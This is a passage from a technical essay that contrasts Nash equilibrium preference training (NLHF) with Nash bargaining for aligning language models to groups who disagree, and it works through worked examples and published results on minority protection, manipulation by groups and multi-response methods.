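where λ is a response's weight. In the whole population, the response with the largest weight therefore beats all the others and is a Condorcet winner. The cycles come from asking a small panel, not from the public's preferences. A preference model is supposed to estimate the public's preferences, so as more people contributed data, the equilibrium would move toward a single response.

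Evidence from elections also suggests that cycles are uncommon. Brandl and colleagues cite a summary of 37 empirical studies, published between 1955 and 2009, which concluded that majority cycles can happen but probably aren't widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a standard political model. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. A language model has far more than fifty possible responses, so these figures don't show how often its votes form a cycle, but they do suggest that a team should check its own data before relying on cycles to protect anyone.

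Even a mixed equilibrium can give no weight to a minority's first choice. Suppose 80% of people divide equally into the three groups of the stew, curry and risotto circle, and all of them rank tofu last. The other 20% want tofu and are split evenly on everything else. The equilibrium gives stew, curry and risotto a probability of one third each and tofu zero, because tofu loses to every other dish by 80–20.

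Under NLHF, people who lose on one prompt can win on another if different people are in the minority each time. But a religious or linguistic minority whose members vote alike could lose on every prompt where its preferences differ from the majority's.

### The minimum share that bargaining guarantees

Bargaining can guarantee every group a minimum. It does so when a team weights each group by its share of the population, sets every fallback at zero, and lets the policy randomize, provided that no utility is negative and every group likes at least one response.

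Let s_m be group m's share and u_m* its utility at the bargaining solution. Let y be the favorite response of group k, which gets a utility of U_k from it. If the policy gives y a small extra probability ε and scales everything else down to make room, each group's utility changes by

$$\varepsilon\,\big(u_m(y)-u_m^*\big)$$

The solution already maximizes the weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so this change can't increase that sum. For a very small ε, this means

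$$\sum_m s_m\,\frac{u_m(y)-u_m^*}{u_m^*}\le 0$$

The shares add up to one, so we can rearrange this as

$$\sum_m s_m\,\frac{u_m(y)}{u_m^*}\le 1$$

None of the terms is negative, so group k's term can't be more than one by itself. Therefore

$$u_k^*\ge s_k\,U_k$$

Under Nash bargaining, a group with 40% of the population gets at least 40% of the utility it would get if the model always gave the group's favorite response. A 49% minority, which might get nothing at the equilibrium, gets at least 49%. When the only options are stew and curry, the vegetarians get exactly the minimum, 0.4. With lasagne on the menu they get 0.7, because bargaining can also lead to compromises.

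The same inequality can protect people whom nobody has identified as a group. Suppose every person is a separate party, and a share s of them have the same favorite response. Among these people, the average of U_i/u_i* is at most 1/s, so if they all get the same fraction of their best utility, that fraction is at least s.

The guarantee fails if its conditions don't hold. If the meat-eaters have a fallback worth 0.5, stew rises to 80% of the suggestions and the vegetarians get 0.2, half the guaranteed minimum. Adding a constant to the rewards can lower the minimum in the same way. With equal weights instead of population shares, each of n groups gets at least 1/n of its best utility, however small it is.

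A guaranteed share is also unsuitable for prompts that have a right answer. If 10% of people want only a false answer and everyone else wants only the true one, size-weighted bargaining gives the false answer 10% of the time. The equilibrium gives the majority's answer, which is better here but would be worse if the majority were mistaken. For such prompts, a team should train the model on correctness instead of preferences.

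### What people choose when asked for a compromise

People's judgments are some evidence about which rule is fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants to advise a local health department on proposals that affected three groups. They compared the proposal that had the largest sum of benefits to the one that had the largest Nash product.

In one scenario, the groups were equally large and the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

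| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. NLHF would also choose the second, because two of the three groups prefer it to each alternative.

Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. The main set used only benefits of 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of its 19,657 possible scenarios, and Moore and colleagues used those cases to compare them. They recruited participants online and showed them the numbers with no chart, one of two kinds of chart, or both, with 102 participants in each of the four conditions. Where the rules disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal with the largest Nash product. The language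 models they tested differed from people in important ways.

The study supports the product over the sum, but it doesn't directly test bargaining against NLHF. Participants chose the "best compromise", a phrase that may steer people away from a proposal that gives one group almost nothing. The third proposal in the table is also the best one for the worst-off group, so participants could have chosen it because they dislike inequality in general. But Moore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bruner in which participants preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the least advantaged.

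### What bargaining asks for in return

The main practical objection to bargaining is that it needs party labels, strengths of preference and fallbacks, which ordinary comparison data lack. Richer questions can help measure strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two provides almost all the missing information. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

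A team must also decide how to divide people into parties, which can change the result. With equal weights, counting beef-eaters and lamb-eaters as separate parties raises stew from half the suggestions to two thirds. Weighting parties by size removes this effect if the two groups have the same tastes, but a minority within a party can still get nothing it wants. Suppose 10 of the 40 vegetarians are vegans who want only tofu, while the other 30 want only a curry made with cream. If all 40 form one party, the policy suggests stew 60% of the time, curry 40% and tofu never, because the guarantee covers only the party's average utility. If the vegans are a separate party, they get tofu 10% of the time and curry falls to 30%.

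Parties can also gain by lying, as Kleine Buening and colleagues identified in 2025. In the lasagne example with weights by size, each group gets a utility of 0.7 if both answer honestly. If the meat-eaters claim that lasagne is worth only 0.4 to them, the policy suggests stew a third of the time and lasagne two thirds. The meat-eaters' true utility rises to 0.8 and the vegetarians' falls to 0.47.

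The lie carries some risk, because if the meat-eaters claim that lasagne is worth less than 0.3, the policy drops it and alternates between stew and curry, which gives them only 0.6. The minimum share also limits the harm to others. Its derivation doesn't assume that the other groups tell the truth, so an honest group with a share s still gets at least s times its best utility if the weights and fallbacks don't change.

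Voting can also be manipulated, but less often. Brandl and colleagues cite a result that voters can't manipulate a maximal lottery when honest votes produce a strict Condorcet winner, which is an advantage where such winners are common. The result doesn't rule out coordinated lying by a large group, since maximal lotteries aren't immune to group manipulation in general.

### Proportional shares without party labels

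Some recent methods try to give minorities a share using only pooled votes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines population-proportional alignment using the ratio between how often the policy gives a response and the share of people who rank it first. If the policy gives a response 20% of the time and 40% of people rank it first, the ratio is 0.5. The definition requires this ratio to stay above a positive minimum for every response that someone ranks first.

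We can't tell from pooled votes exactly how many people rank a response first, but we can find an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer curry to stew, at most 40% can have curry as their favorite. For each response, the method takes its lowest vote share against any alternative as the upper limit. It then sets the policy's probabilities in proportion to these limits. With only stew and curry, the result is 60% stew and 40% curry, the same as size-weighted bargaining with zero fallbacks.

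With lasagne added, the limits are 60% for stew, 40% for lasagne and 40% for curry. Dividing each limit by their total of 140% gives stew 43% of the suggestions and the other two dishes 29% each. The meat-eaters get a utility of about 0.63 and the vegetarians 0.49. Both groups would be better off with lasagne every time, but the method is designed for proportional shares of first choices, and nobody ranks lasagne first.

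Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee these shares and always choose a Condorcet winner, because always choosing that winner leaves no share for anyone else's favorite. They therefore include a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares toward the response with the highest limit.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a random recommendation, RLHF won 78% of the time and NLHF 77%, but both had a lowest ratio of zero, meaning each never recommended at least one film that some people ranked first. The most proportional setting of the new method raised the lowest ratio to 0.49 but won only 60% of the time. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and about 0.1 under one intermediate setting of the new method.

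The results for language models were mixed. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about favorite colors. Compared with DPO, the most proportional setting raised the lowest ratio from zero to 0.09 but lowered the win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%. On a general instruction dataset with groups that preferred different writing styles, the ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50 and the win rate fell by less than a percentage point. When the groups differed in how expert they wanted answers to be, the ratio rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences on the instruction dataset and sorted the responses into groups, so those results depend on its judgments.

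### Offering several answers

A model that can show several responses has less need to favor one group over another. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that offers k responses and lets the user pick. It measures how often the user likes at least one of them at least as much as a single response from a rival model. The highest rate any method can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two responses and five sixths for five.

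Drawing several responses from an NLHF policy doesn't achieve this. If the policy always gives the majority's favorite, a vegetarian who asks for five suggestions gets stew five times. Cai and Zheng prove that the guaranteed rate can stay barely above one half no matter how many responses the model draws.

Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits a policy and wins when a user prefers its response to those of all k others. If every player uses the same equilibrium policy, k independent draws from that policy achieve the k/(k + 1) rate. The game rewards variety because players who give the same popular response split the users who prefer it.

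Suppose 60% of people want only stew, 40% want only curry, and ties between identical suggestions are broken at random. With two responses, the equilibrium policy suggests stew 80% of the time. With five, it suggests stew about 62% of the time, and someone who wants curry sees at least one curry about 91% of the time. As the number of responses grows, the policy approaches the 60–40 mix that size-weighted bargaining gives.

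Small groups are guaranteed protection only when the policy gives many responses. With k responses, the guarantee forces the policy to sometimes include a particular response only if more than 1/(k + 1) of people have it as their favorite. Two responses are enough for a 40% group, but a 10% group needs ten. Few users would read ten answers, though Cai and Zheng suggest that a smaller model could predict which one the user would prefer. The method doesn't help when the model must take a single action for everyone.

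Training such a policy is also harder than training one with NLHF. When the policy gives more than one response, no general result shows that self-play reaches the equilibrium. If a policy is trained to give five responses but the product shows one, its guaranteed win rate is only one sixth.

### Matching a method to the question

A team that serves people who disagree can start from what it most wants to guarantee:

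| What the team wants | Method to consider | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never to overrule a majority | NLHF | A 49% minority may get nothing |
| Good average utility from votes alone | NLHF | The guarantee doesn't cover how utility is divided |
| A minimum for every group, and compromises where they exist | Nash bargaining, weighted by size | Needs party labels, strengths of preference and fallbacks |
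| Shares that reflect people's first choices, without party labels | Population-proportional alignment | Can miss a compromise that everyone likes |
| Several answers for each user to choose from | The multi-player game of Cai and Zheng | Small groups need many answers, and training may not converge |
| The right answer to a factual question | Training on correctness | Needs a reliable way to check answers |

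## Where equilibrium and bargaining do meet

A good objection to treating equilibrium and bargaining as separate ideas is that Nash himself derived the bargaining solution from an equilibrium. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) reaches the solution in two ways, from axioms and by modeling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. Economists call work that takes the second approach the Nash program.

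The objection is correct that a suitably designed game between two parties has the bargaining solution as its equilibrium. But the players in that game are the parties, and their strategies are demands, offers and threats. In the preference game, the players are policies competing for votes.

### Demands made at the same time

In the Nash demand game, two parties each name the utility they want without seeing the other's demand. If some available outcome gives both what they asked for, they get it. Otherwise, each gets its fallback.

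Suppose the meat-eaters and the vegetarians each send a negotiator to divide the dinner suggestions, with fallbacks of zero. If one demands 70% and the other 30%, neither can do better by changing its demand alone, since a smaller demand would get it less and a larger one would push the total over 100%, leaving it with nothing. The same is true of every other split that adds up to 100%, such as 50–50 or 90–10, so all of them are equilibria. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to demand everything, although both then get nothing.

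To choose among these equilibria, Nash made the limit slightly uncertain, which he called smoothing the game. Demands that add up to a little over 100% can still succeed, with a probability h that falls quickly towards zero as the excess grows. If the parties demand x₁ and x₂, their expected payoffs are x₁h and x₂h.

Asking for one more percentage point would raise the payoff from a deal by 3.3% for a negotiator who is asking for 30%, but by only 1.4% for one who is asking for 70%. It would reduce the chance of a deal equally for both. If the risk is just large enough to stop the 70% negotiator from asking for more, the 30% negotiator will still raise its demand. Both will stop only when their demands are equal.

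In general, the demands that maximize x₁x₂h are an equilibrium. With x₂ held fixed, they also maximize x₁h, so the first party can't gain by changing its demand, and the same is true of the second. As the uncertainty shrinks, these demands approach the available outcome with the largest product x₁x₂, which is the bargaining solution.

Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, use a formula for h in which ε sets the amount of uncertainty. For the dinner suggestions, when ε = 0.1, each side demands 54.6% and the demands succeed 92% of the time. When ε = 0.01, each side demands 50.5% and the demands succeed 99% of the time.

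In an early textbook quoted by Duman and Trockel, Luce and Raiffa accept the mathematics of smoothing but don't see why it is relevant. Duman and Trockel themselves object that the equal split comes from a smoothing that already treats the parties equally. They let the probability of success fall faster for one party than for the other, with the difference set by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.6, the dinner demands approach 60–40. Every efficient split that gives both parties something is the stable outcome for exactly one value of α.

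Equal treatment is still the natural assumption if both demands succeed or fail together. But a team can't use the demand game to decide whether to weight the groups equally or by size, because a suitable smoothing supports either choice.

### Offers made in turn

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) replaced simultaneous demands with alternating offers. One player proposes how to divide a pie of size 1. The other either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or rejects the offer and makes the next proposal. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but each player would rather get the same share sooner than later.

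Suppose that a share received one round later is worth only δ times as much, and let x be the share that a proposer gets. A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δx now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest, so

$$x = 1-\delta x, \qquad x=\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

| δ | First proposer | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
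| 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.99 | 50.25% | 49.75% |

As delay becomes cheaper, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches one half each, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

This result depends on a stricter kind of equilibrium than Nash's. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, one player could plan to refuse anything below 90%, and the other's best response would be to give in. Rubinstein's perfect equilibrium requires each player's plan to be the best choice at every point in the bargaining. A player offered 60% would do better to take it than to wait, so the plan to refuse can't be part of a perfect equilibrium.

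Unequal patience leads to unequal shares. If the first proposer's δ is 0.99 and the other player's is 0.98, the first proposer gets 67%. *The Bargaining Problem* assumes that the parties are equal in bargaining skill, and equal patience plays a similar role in Rubinstein's model. Rubinstein also shows that if each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses less than the other player gets the whole pie.

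*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies a version of the bargaining game in which players worry about breakdown instead of delay. After each rejected offer, there is a small chance that the talks end and the players are left with their fallbacks. As that chance shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

When only the vegetarians have a fallback, the recipe site worth 0.5, and they propose first, they get 76.3% of the suggestions if each rejection has a 10% chance of ending the talks. With a 1% chance, they get 75.1%. As the chance approaches zero, their share approaches 75%, the same share the bargaining formula gives.

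The site helps the vegetarians much less in the talks if they can choose to leave for it after rejecting an offer but are never forced to. With δ at 0.99 for both sides and no risk of breakdown, they get 50.5% when they propose first, compared with 50.25% if they had no site. Threatening to leave gains them little because leaving would give them about what they get by staying. So a team that uses a group's outside alternative as its disagreement point is assuming that talks could collapse and leave the group with that alternative.

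The alternating-offers result also depends on fixed disagreement payoffs. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties play a separate game in every period without an agreement. They found that the negotiation can then have several perfect equilibria.

### The zero-sum game over threats

The 1953 version of Nash's paper extends bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. Each party first commits to a threat, which it must carry out if the parties fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and then the parties bargain.

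The calculation is simplest with transferable utility, which means that the parties can pass utility to each other one for one, for example as money. Let T be the total they can share, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if they carry out the threats. Each party gets its fallback plus half of the surplus T − d₁ − d₂, so

$$u_1=\frac{T+(d_1-d_2)}{2}, \qquad u_2=\frac{T-(d_1-d_2)}{2}$$

The threats affect the result only through the difference d₁ − d₂. The first party wants to maximize that difference and the second wants to minimize it, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. If there is 10 to share and the threat game has a value of 2, the first party gets 6 and the second gets 4.

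Here is an invented case with those numbers. Two companies, North and South, can earn 10 together. Without an agreement, each can either carry on as usual or sue the other. Each cell gives North's payoff first:

| | South carries on | South sues |
|---|---|---|
| North carries on | 4, 5 | 2, 4 |
| North sues | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |

If neither company could make commitments, both would carry on, because suing costs each of them money whatever the other does. That is the Nash equilibrium of this table, and it gives South 5. When the companies choose threats, only North's payoff minus South's matters, which North wants to raise and South wants to lower. This difference is 2 if both sue. It would fall to −2 if only North carried on and rise to 3 if only South did, so both threaten to sue. They then agree on 6 for North and 4 for South without going to court.

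South ends up with less than the 5 it would have had with no threats and no deal. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows more generally that bargaining from threats can leave a player worse off than it would be in a Nash equilibrium. The paper studies compromises between agents that cannot communicate, where the choice of disagreement point is particularly unclear.

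North does better because suing hurts South more than it hurts North. The same problem would affect a language model if a team let the fallbacks depend on what the groups could do to each other. A team that doesn't want to reward the ability to do harm should set the disagreement point itself instead of letting the parties' threats determine it.

Treutlein also shows that the bargaining solution can be unstable with more than two parties, because some of them may do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. This is a practical concern for a shared model if a few of the groups could afford to train their own.

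### Why the preference game has nothing to bargain over

In each of these negotiations, the parties lose something if they don't agree. The preference game has no such loss, because every comparison gives one vote to one of the players.

Let v be the share of votes that the first policy wins, so the second wins 1 − v. Each player can secure 1/2 whatever the other does, so 1/2 is the natural fallback for both. Their gains are v − 1/2 and 1/2 − v, and the Nash product is

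$$\left(v-\tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac12-v\right)=-\left(v-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

This product is never positive, so no agreement makes both players better off. Its maximum is zero, when v is 1/2. Every policy gets 1/2 against a copy of itself, so two policies that always suggest stew reach the maximum, as do two that always suggest curry, or even plain toast, which nobody wants. The Nash product therefore doesn't select a policy.

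Setting the fallbacks to zero doesn't break the tie between pairs of identical policies, because the product becomes v(1 − v), which is also highest at v = 1/2. The penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't break it either, because the payoffs still add up to one and identical policies still get half each.

In Nash's threat model, the threat game is the preference game itself, because the difference between the two payoffs is 2v − 1, the majority margin. In the 60–40 dinner case, both players would threaten to always suggest stew. They would then agree to take half the votes each, which they could achieve by both suggesting curry every time. The policy that NLHF trains is therefore only the threat, and the agreement does not determine which policy the players actually follow.

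For a non-cooperative game to produce a compromise between meat-eaters and vegetarians, a team would have to make those two groups the players and give each its own utilities. Maximizing the Nash product directly requires the same information.

### Equilibrium and bargaining in the same work

Zhong and colleagues use both ideas, applying Nash welfare when each party's preferences fit a reward function and a von Neumann winner when they don't, for example because a party's own choices form a cycle.

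They keep the party labels in both cases. To find the winner, they calculate each party's majority margins separately, average them with equal weights, and subtract an allowance for error. The party that has compared a pair of responses least often determines the allowance for that pair. They then solve the resulting zero-sum game for each prompt.

The allowance subtracted from a pair's margin can be large. With one prompt, three dishes, two parties and 95% confidence, it is 0.12 if each party has supplied 1,000 comparisons of the pair. A 60–40 result, a margin of 0.2, then counts as 0.08. If one party has supplied only 100 comparisons, the allowance is 0.38 and the same result counts as a loss.

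With enough data, no rival can beat the learned policy by much in the averaged vote. If each party's own preferences are transitive, meaning free of cycles, the policy rarely gives a response that every party would swap for the same alternative. But the policy can still give nothing to a party that is always outvoted. A team that switches methods because its data don't fit a reward function therefore loses the protection that Nash welfare offers minorities.

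When two parties make Bradley–Terry choices, the winner has the highest total reward, but with three parties it may not. If one party's reward for stew is 3 higher than for curry and the other two parties' rewards for stew are each 1 lower, stew has the higher total but loses to curry with 49.7% of the averaged vote.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, combine the two ideas in a single training run. Their optimizer is for networks with several losses, and it has two phases:

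1. It divides the network's parameters into blocks, one for each loss. Each block tries to reduce only its own loss until the blocks are close to a Nash equilibrium.
2. It uses the losses at that point as the disagreement point. It then trains the whole network to maximize the product of the improvements, with a pull back toward the starting point that weakens over time.

This has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma with a binding contract, where the equilibrium is what happens without cooperation and bargaining improves on it. In practice, both phases are approximate. The equilibrium test only checks that each block's gradient is small. The second phase uses a smoothed version of the product that stays defined when a loss gets worse than its fallback, so it doesn't guarantee that every loss improves.

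The main experiment trained a small network to solve an equation for fluid flow, with one loss for each of three regions. At the best learning rate, the new method's total test loss averaged 1.15 over ten runs and the closest competitor's averaged 1.22, a gap smaller than either method's standard deviation. The gap was much wider at lower learning rates, but the new method's first phase always ran at its own, higher rate, which probably helped it.

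Foglia and colleagues also trained an image generator against a second network that detects fakes, and the bargaining phase improved the images. This can only work if the two networks' losses aren't exact opposites, whereas the payoffs in the preference game are.

In both experiments, the parties were losses and the players were blocks of parameters. Neither experiment involved human preferences, so the results don't show whether an equilibrium would be a fair fallback for groups of people.

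*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) calculates both an equilibrium and the Nash bargaining solution for the same conversations. Two language models negotiate by message, and each one's strategy is an instruction about how to write, such as what tone to use. In one task they trade fruit, and each one's payoff is the change in the value of its basket. In another they schedule a meeting, and each one's payoff is the value it places on the agreed day, or zero if they don't agree. A language model calculates the payoffs from the conversation.

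The menu of tones began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". Gemp and colleagues repeatedly solved for a coarse correlated equilibrium, had a language model propose new tones, and added the one that did best against that equilibrium. This kind of equilibrium is less strict than Nash's. The players can follow shared random recommendations, as long as neither would gain by deciding in advance to ignore them.

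In fruit trading, the final equilibrium mostly used the tones "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic", while the Nash bargaining solution was "calm". Gemp and colleagues suggest that the traders may gain more in total if both stay calm, even though a pushier tone may help one trader alone. In scheduling, the two solutions were roughly the same. Gemp and colleagues add that scheduling is exactly a two-person bargaining problem, so a developer might prefer to train models to imitate the bargaining solution for that task.

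These results are illustrations rather than strong evidence about how to negotiate, because they come from one run per task and the models didn't follow tone instructions reliably. A classifier choosing among three tones for the fruit-trading messages recognized "calm" 69% of the time but "submissive" only 17%, which is worse than guessing.

The disagreement point is also questionable. Gemp and colleagues set the value of "no deal" just below each player's lowest possible payoff. In fruit trading, a bad trade has a negative payoff, while walking away is worth zero. The Nash product can therefore count a trade as a gain for a player who would have done better to refuse it.

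## How to tell which Nash a paper or a proposal means

You can usually tell whether a method uses Nash equilibrium or Nash bargaining by asking five questions. The word "Nash" in a title isn't enough, because both can appear in the same paper. Words such as "self-play", "negotiation" and "population" aren't enough either. The answer to the first question is often in the abstract, while answering the last requires finding the formula that training optimizes.

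| Question | NLHF | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who are the players? | Policies | People, groups or objectives |
| 2. Do their payoffs sum to a constant? | Yes | No, because all of them can lose if they fail to agree |
| 3. Does the method keep each party's utility separate? | No, it pools everyone's votes | Yes |
| 4. Is there a disagreement point? | No | Yes, though often an unstated zero |
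| 5. What does training optimize? | The worst-case win rate | The product of gains |

Checking what a player chooses helps answer the first question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes NLHF as a game in which two policies each propose something that a person should prefer. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) is about prediction models that must serve several groups. Its players are the groups, and each makes concessions to reach a compromise.

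To answer the second question, a reader should include the no-deal outcome when checking whether the sum is constant. When two groups divide the dinner suggestions, their shares add up to 100% in every agreement, but both get nothing if they fail to agree.

Pairwise comparisons don't settle the third question, because both methods can learn from them. The definition of the preference model is a better clue. If it refers to "a randomly chosen annotator", as it does in Horwitz and colleagues, the method has pooled the votes. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) also covers learning from pairwise comparisons, but its fair algorithms keep the users separate and use Nash welfare. In a simulation where five or seven of ten users shared a favorite option, algorithms that maximized total utility increasingly served that group, while the fair ones kept the worst-off user's welfare high.

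For the fourth question, the reader can look for a term subtracted from each party's utility. If a formula multiplies utilities and subtracts nothing, the disagreement point is zero.

The fifth question requires care with notation. A sum of logarithms of utilities is another form of a product of gains, but many preference-training losses contain logarithms of probabilities, which have nothing to do with bargaining. A method can also be about bargaining without using Nash's solution. For example, the method in *Maximin Relative Improvement* corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

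When a method has several stages, the answers can differ from one stage to the next. For example, the optimizer of Foglia and colleagues first searches for an equilibrium and then uses bargaining.

### Many players that are still policies

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends NLHF from two players to any number. Its method, MNPO, could easily be mistaken for bargaining because it has many players, its motivation is the diversity of annotators, and its update rule contains a product.

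However, the players are policies, and in the main version they are recent checkpoints of the model in training. The product multiplies the probabilities that the opponents assign to a response, not anyone's gains, and this produces a kind of average opponent.

Adding players may not change the target either. In MNPO's update rule, a response's score is its average win rate against the opponents. If all the opponents use the same policy, this average equals the win rate against one of them, so a policy that is the best reply to one copy of itself is also the best reply to ten. The shared equilibrium is then the same as NLHF's, and the extra opponents only affect how training reaches it. In Cai and Zheng's game, by contrast, a player must beat all its opponents at once.

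A second version gives each policy its own reward model. Like bargaining, this keeps several objectives separate, but it has no disagreement point or product of gains. It also produces several policies instead of one agreement. The payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so Wu, Huang and colleagues give no guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They suggest training might find a "population equilibrium", meaning a population of policies, not people.

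They trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The main version of MNPO scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.1% for INPO, the strongest earlier method they tested. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, it scored 52.3% against INPO's 48.0%. These results don't test how well MNPO handles a divided public, because the preferences came from reward models that give each response a score, and one set of scores can't produce a cycle.

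### A leader and a follower

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) change the order of moves. One policy, the Leader, gives a response, and the other, the Follower, sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player moves before the other.

The Leader-Follower method belongs with NLHF, although its solution is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The votes are still pooled, each vote one policy wins is still a vote the other loses, and the Leader still maximizes its worst-case win rate. The sequence of a proposal and a reply resembles Rubinstein's alternating offers, but the Follower can't accept the Leader's response, and there is nothing to agree on.

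The order of moves changes the result when votes form a cycle. In the earlier population, 40% of people rank A over B over C, 30% rank B over C over A, and 30% rank C over A over B. NLHF gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. The Leader always gives A, because the Follower moves second and its best reply beats A by less than it would beat B or C. That reply is C, which 60% of people prefer to A.

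This is useful when a person can ask for another answer. If the three groups are equally large, three draws from the NLHF policy include a given person's favorite 70% of the time. A Leader response followed by two Follower responses covers the whole cycle, so that person's favorite is always among the three.

In tests on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Leader tied with a policy trained by Nash-MD, and the Follower beat that policy about 59% of the time. Both comparisons used a preference model as the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the Leader 35.0%, compared with 8.8% before this training. But the Follower's accuracy in following checkable instructions was 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%.

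### Sentences as bargaining parties

*S2T-RLHF* uses Nash bargaining, with the sentences of a single response as the parties. A reward model gives the whole response one score, and the method estimates each sentence's share. It deletes a word from a sentence, measures how the score changes, and uses a few such changes to estimate the sentence's influence. It then sets weights with the same equation as Nash-MTL and divides the reward in proportion to the resulting utilities. A second stage divides each sentence's share among its words.

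The appendix defines bargaining with a disagreement point, but the method's formula doesn't subtract one, so the disagreement point is zero. The result also isn't a Nash bargain over the reward itself. If two sentences affect the score independently and one has twice the influence of the other, the more influential sentence gets two thirds of the reward, whereas equal parties bargaining over a fixed sum with disagreement points of zero would each get half.

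The paper uses Nash bargaining "not for its game-theoretic interpretation" but for properties such as symmetry, and notes that other rules with similar properties could replace it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of comparisons with standard RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied 10.5%. This result is evidence about dividing credit within a response. It doesn't involve people's separate interests, because one reward model has already combined their judgments.

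### Self-play as practice at negotiating

In Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Negotiate*, self-play means that a model negotiates with a frozen copy of itself. The two are given a moral dilemma and opposing personas, such as a cost minimizer and a quality maximizer, and negotiate for up to seven rounds. A language model scores the final answer from 0 to 5 if they agree, and the reward is zero if they don't.

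This is neither NLHF nor Nash bargaining, although it has parties, talks and something that looks like a disagreement point. The method has only one reward, so it has no separate gains to multiply. The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective about expanding knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how well the answer serves each persona.

Training improved the model's ability to resolve conflicts. On 100 new conflicts, GPT-5.2 rated the trained model's resolutions above the original Qwen3-14B's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent, depending on the method used to select the models' words. The average number of rounds needed to agree fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. Anantaprayoon and colleagues caution that faster agreement could mean a premature compromise, and they didn't test which part of the training caused the improvement.

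Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use Nash's name most loosely, in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. They move a model's answers to moral dilemmas toward a country's values by using four personas built from survey data. One step, which they call "bargaining-inspired" and for which they cite Nash, scores each possible answer by how much closer it comes to each persona's view than the unmodified model did. The unmodified model therefore acts somewhat like a disagreement point, but the step averages the scores, with extra weight on losses, instead of multiplying them as Nash bargaining does. The full method reduced the mismatch with people's measured preferences by 10% to 24% on six of seven models, mostly through other steps.

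### Mistakes about what NLHF promises people

None of these papers treats NLHF as Nash bargaining, and a handful of searches found no other published text that does. The six mistakes below are therefore ones that readers could easily make because the two ideas share a name, not errors quoted from anyone's work.

The first is to justify NLHF by Nash's bargaining axioms. Those axioms lead to maximizing the product of gains, and NLHF can violate even the least controversial of them, Pareto efficiency. Suppose we add a vegetable pie to the three-dish circle of stew, curry and risotto. Everyone gives their favorite dish a utility of 1, their second choice 0.9, the pie 0.8 and their last choice 0. For each of the original dishes, two thirds of people prefer it to the pie, so the equilibrium never suggests the pie. It suggests each of the other dishes a third of the time, which gives everyone an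 average utility of 0.63. Equal-weight Nash bargaining would always suggest the pie, which would give everyone 0.8.

A team that cited Nash's bargaining axioms to justify NLHF would be claiming that no other policy is better for everybody, but in this case another policy is. The consistency theorem of Brandl and colleagues is the right theoretical argument for the equilibrium.

NLHF can give a 49% minority nothing, so expecting it to find a fair compromise between groups is a related mistake. The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for it concerns average utility, not how utility is divided. A team that expects a fair compromise might decide not to record which group each annotator belongs to. Then, even with a good overall win rate, it couldn't check whether the same people lost every time.

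*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (2024) assigns players a predetermined result, the disagreement point, if they fail to agree. NLHF has nothing like this. Its reference policy is also a starting point of a kind, but the penalty for moving away from it doesn't depend on who gains or loses from the change.

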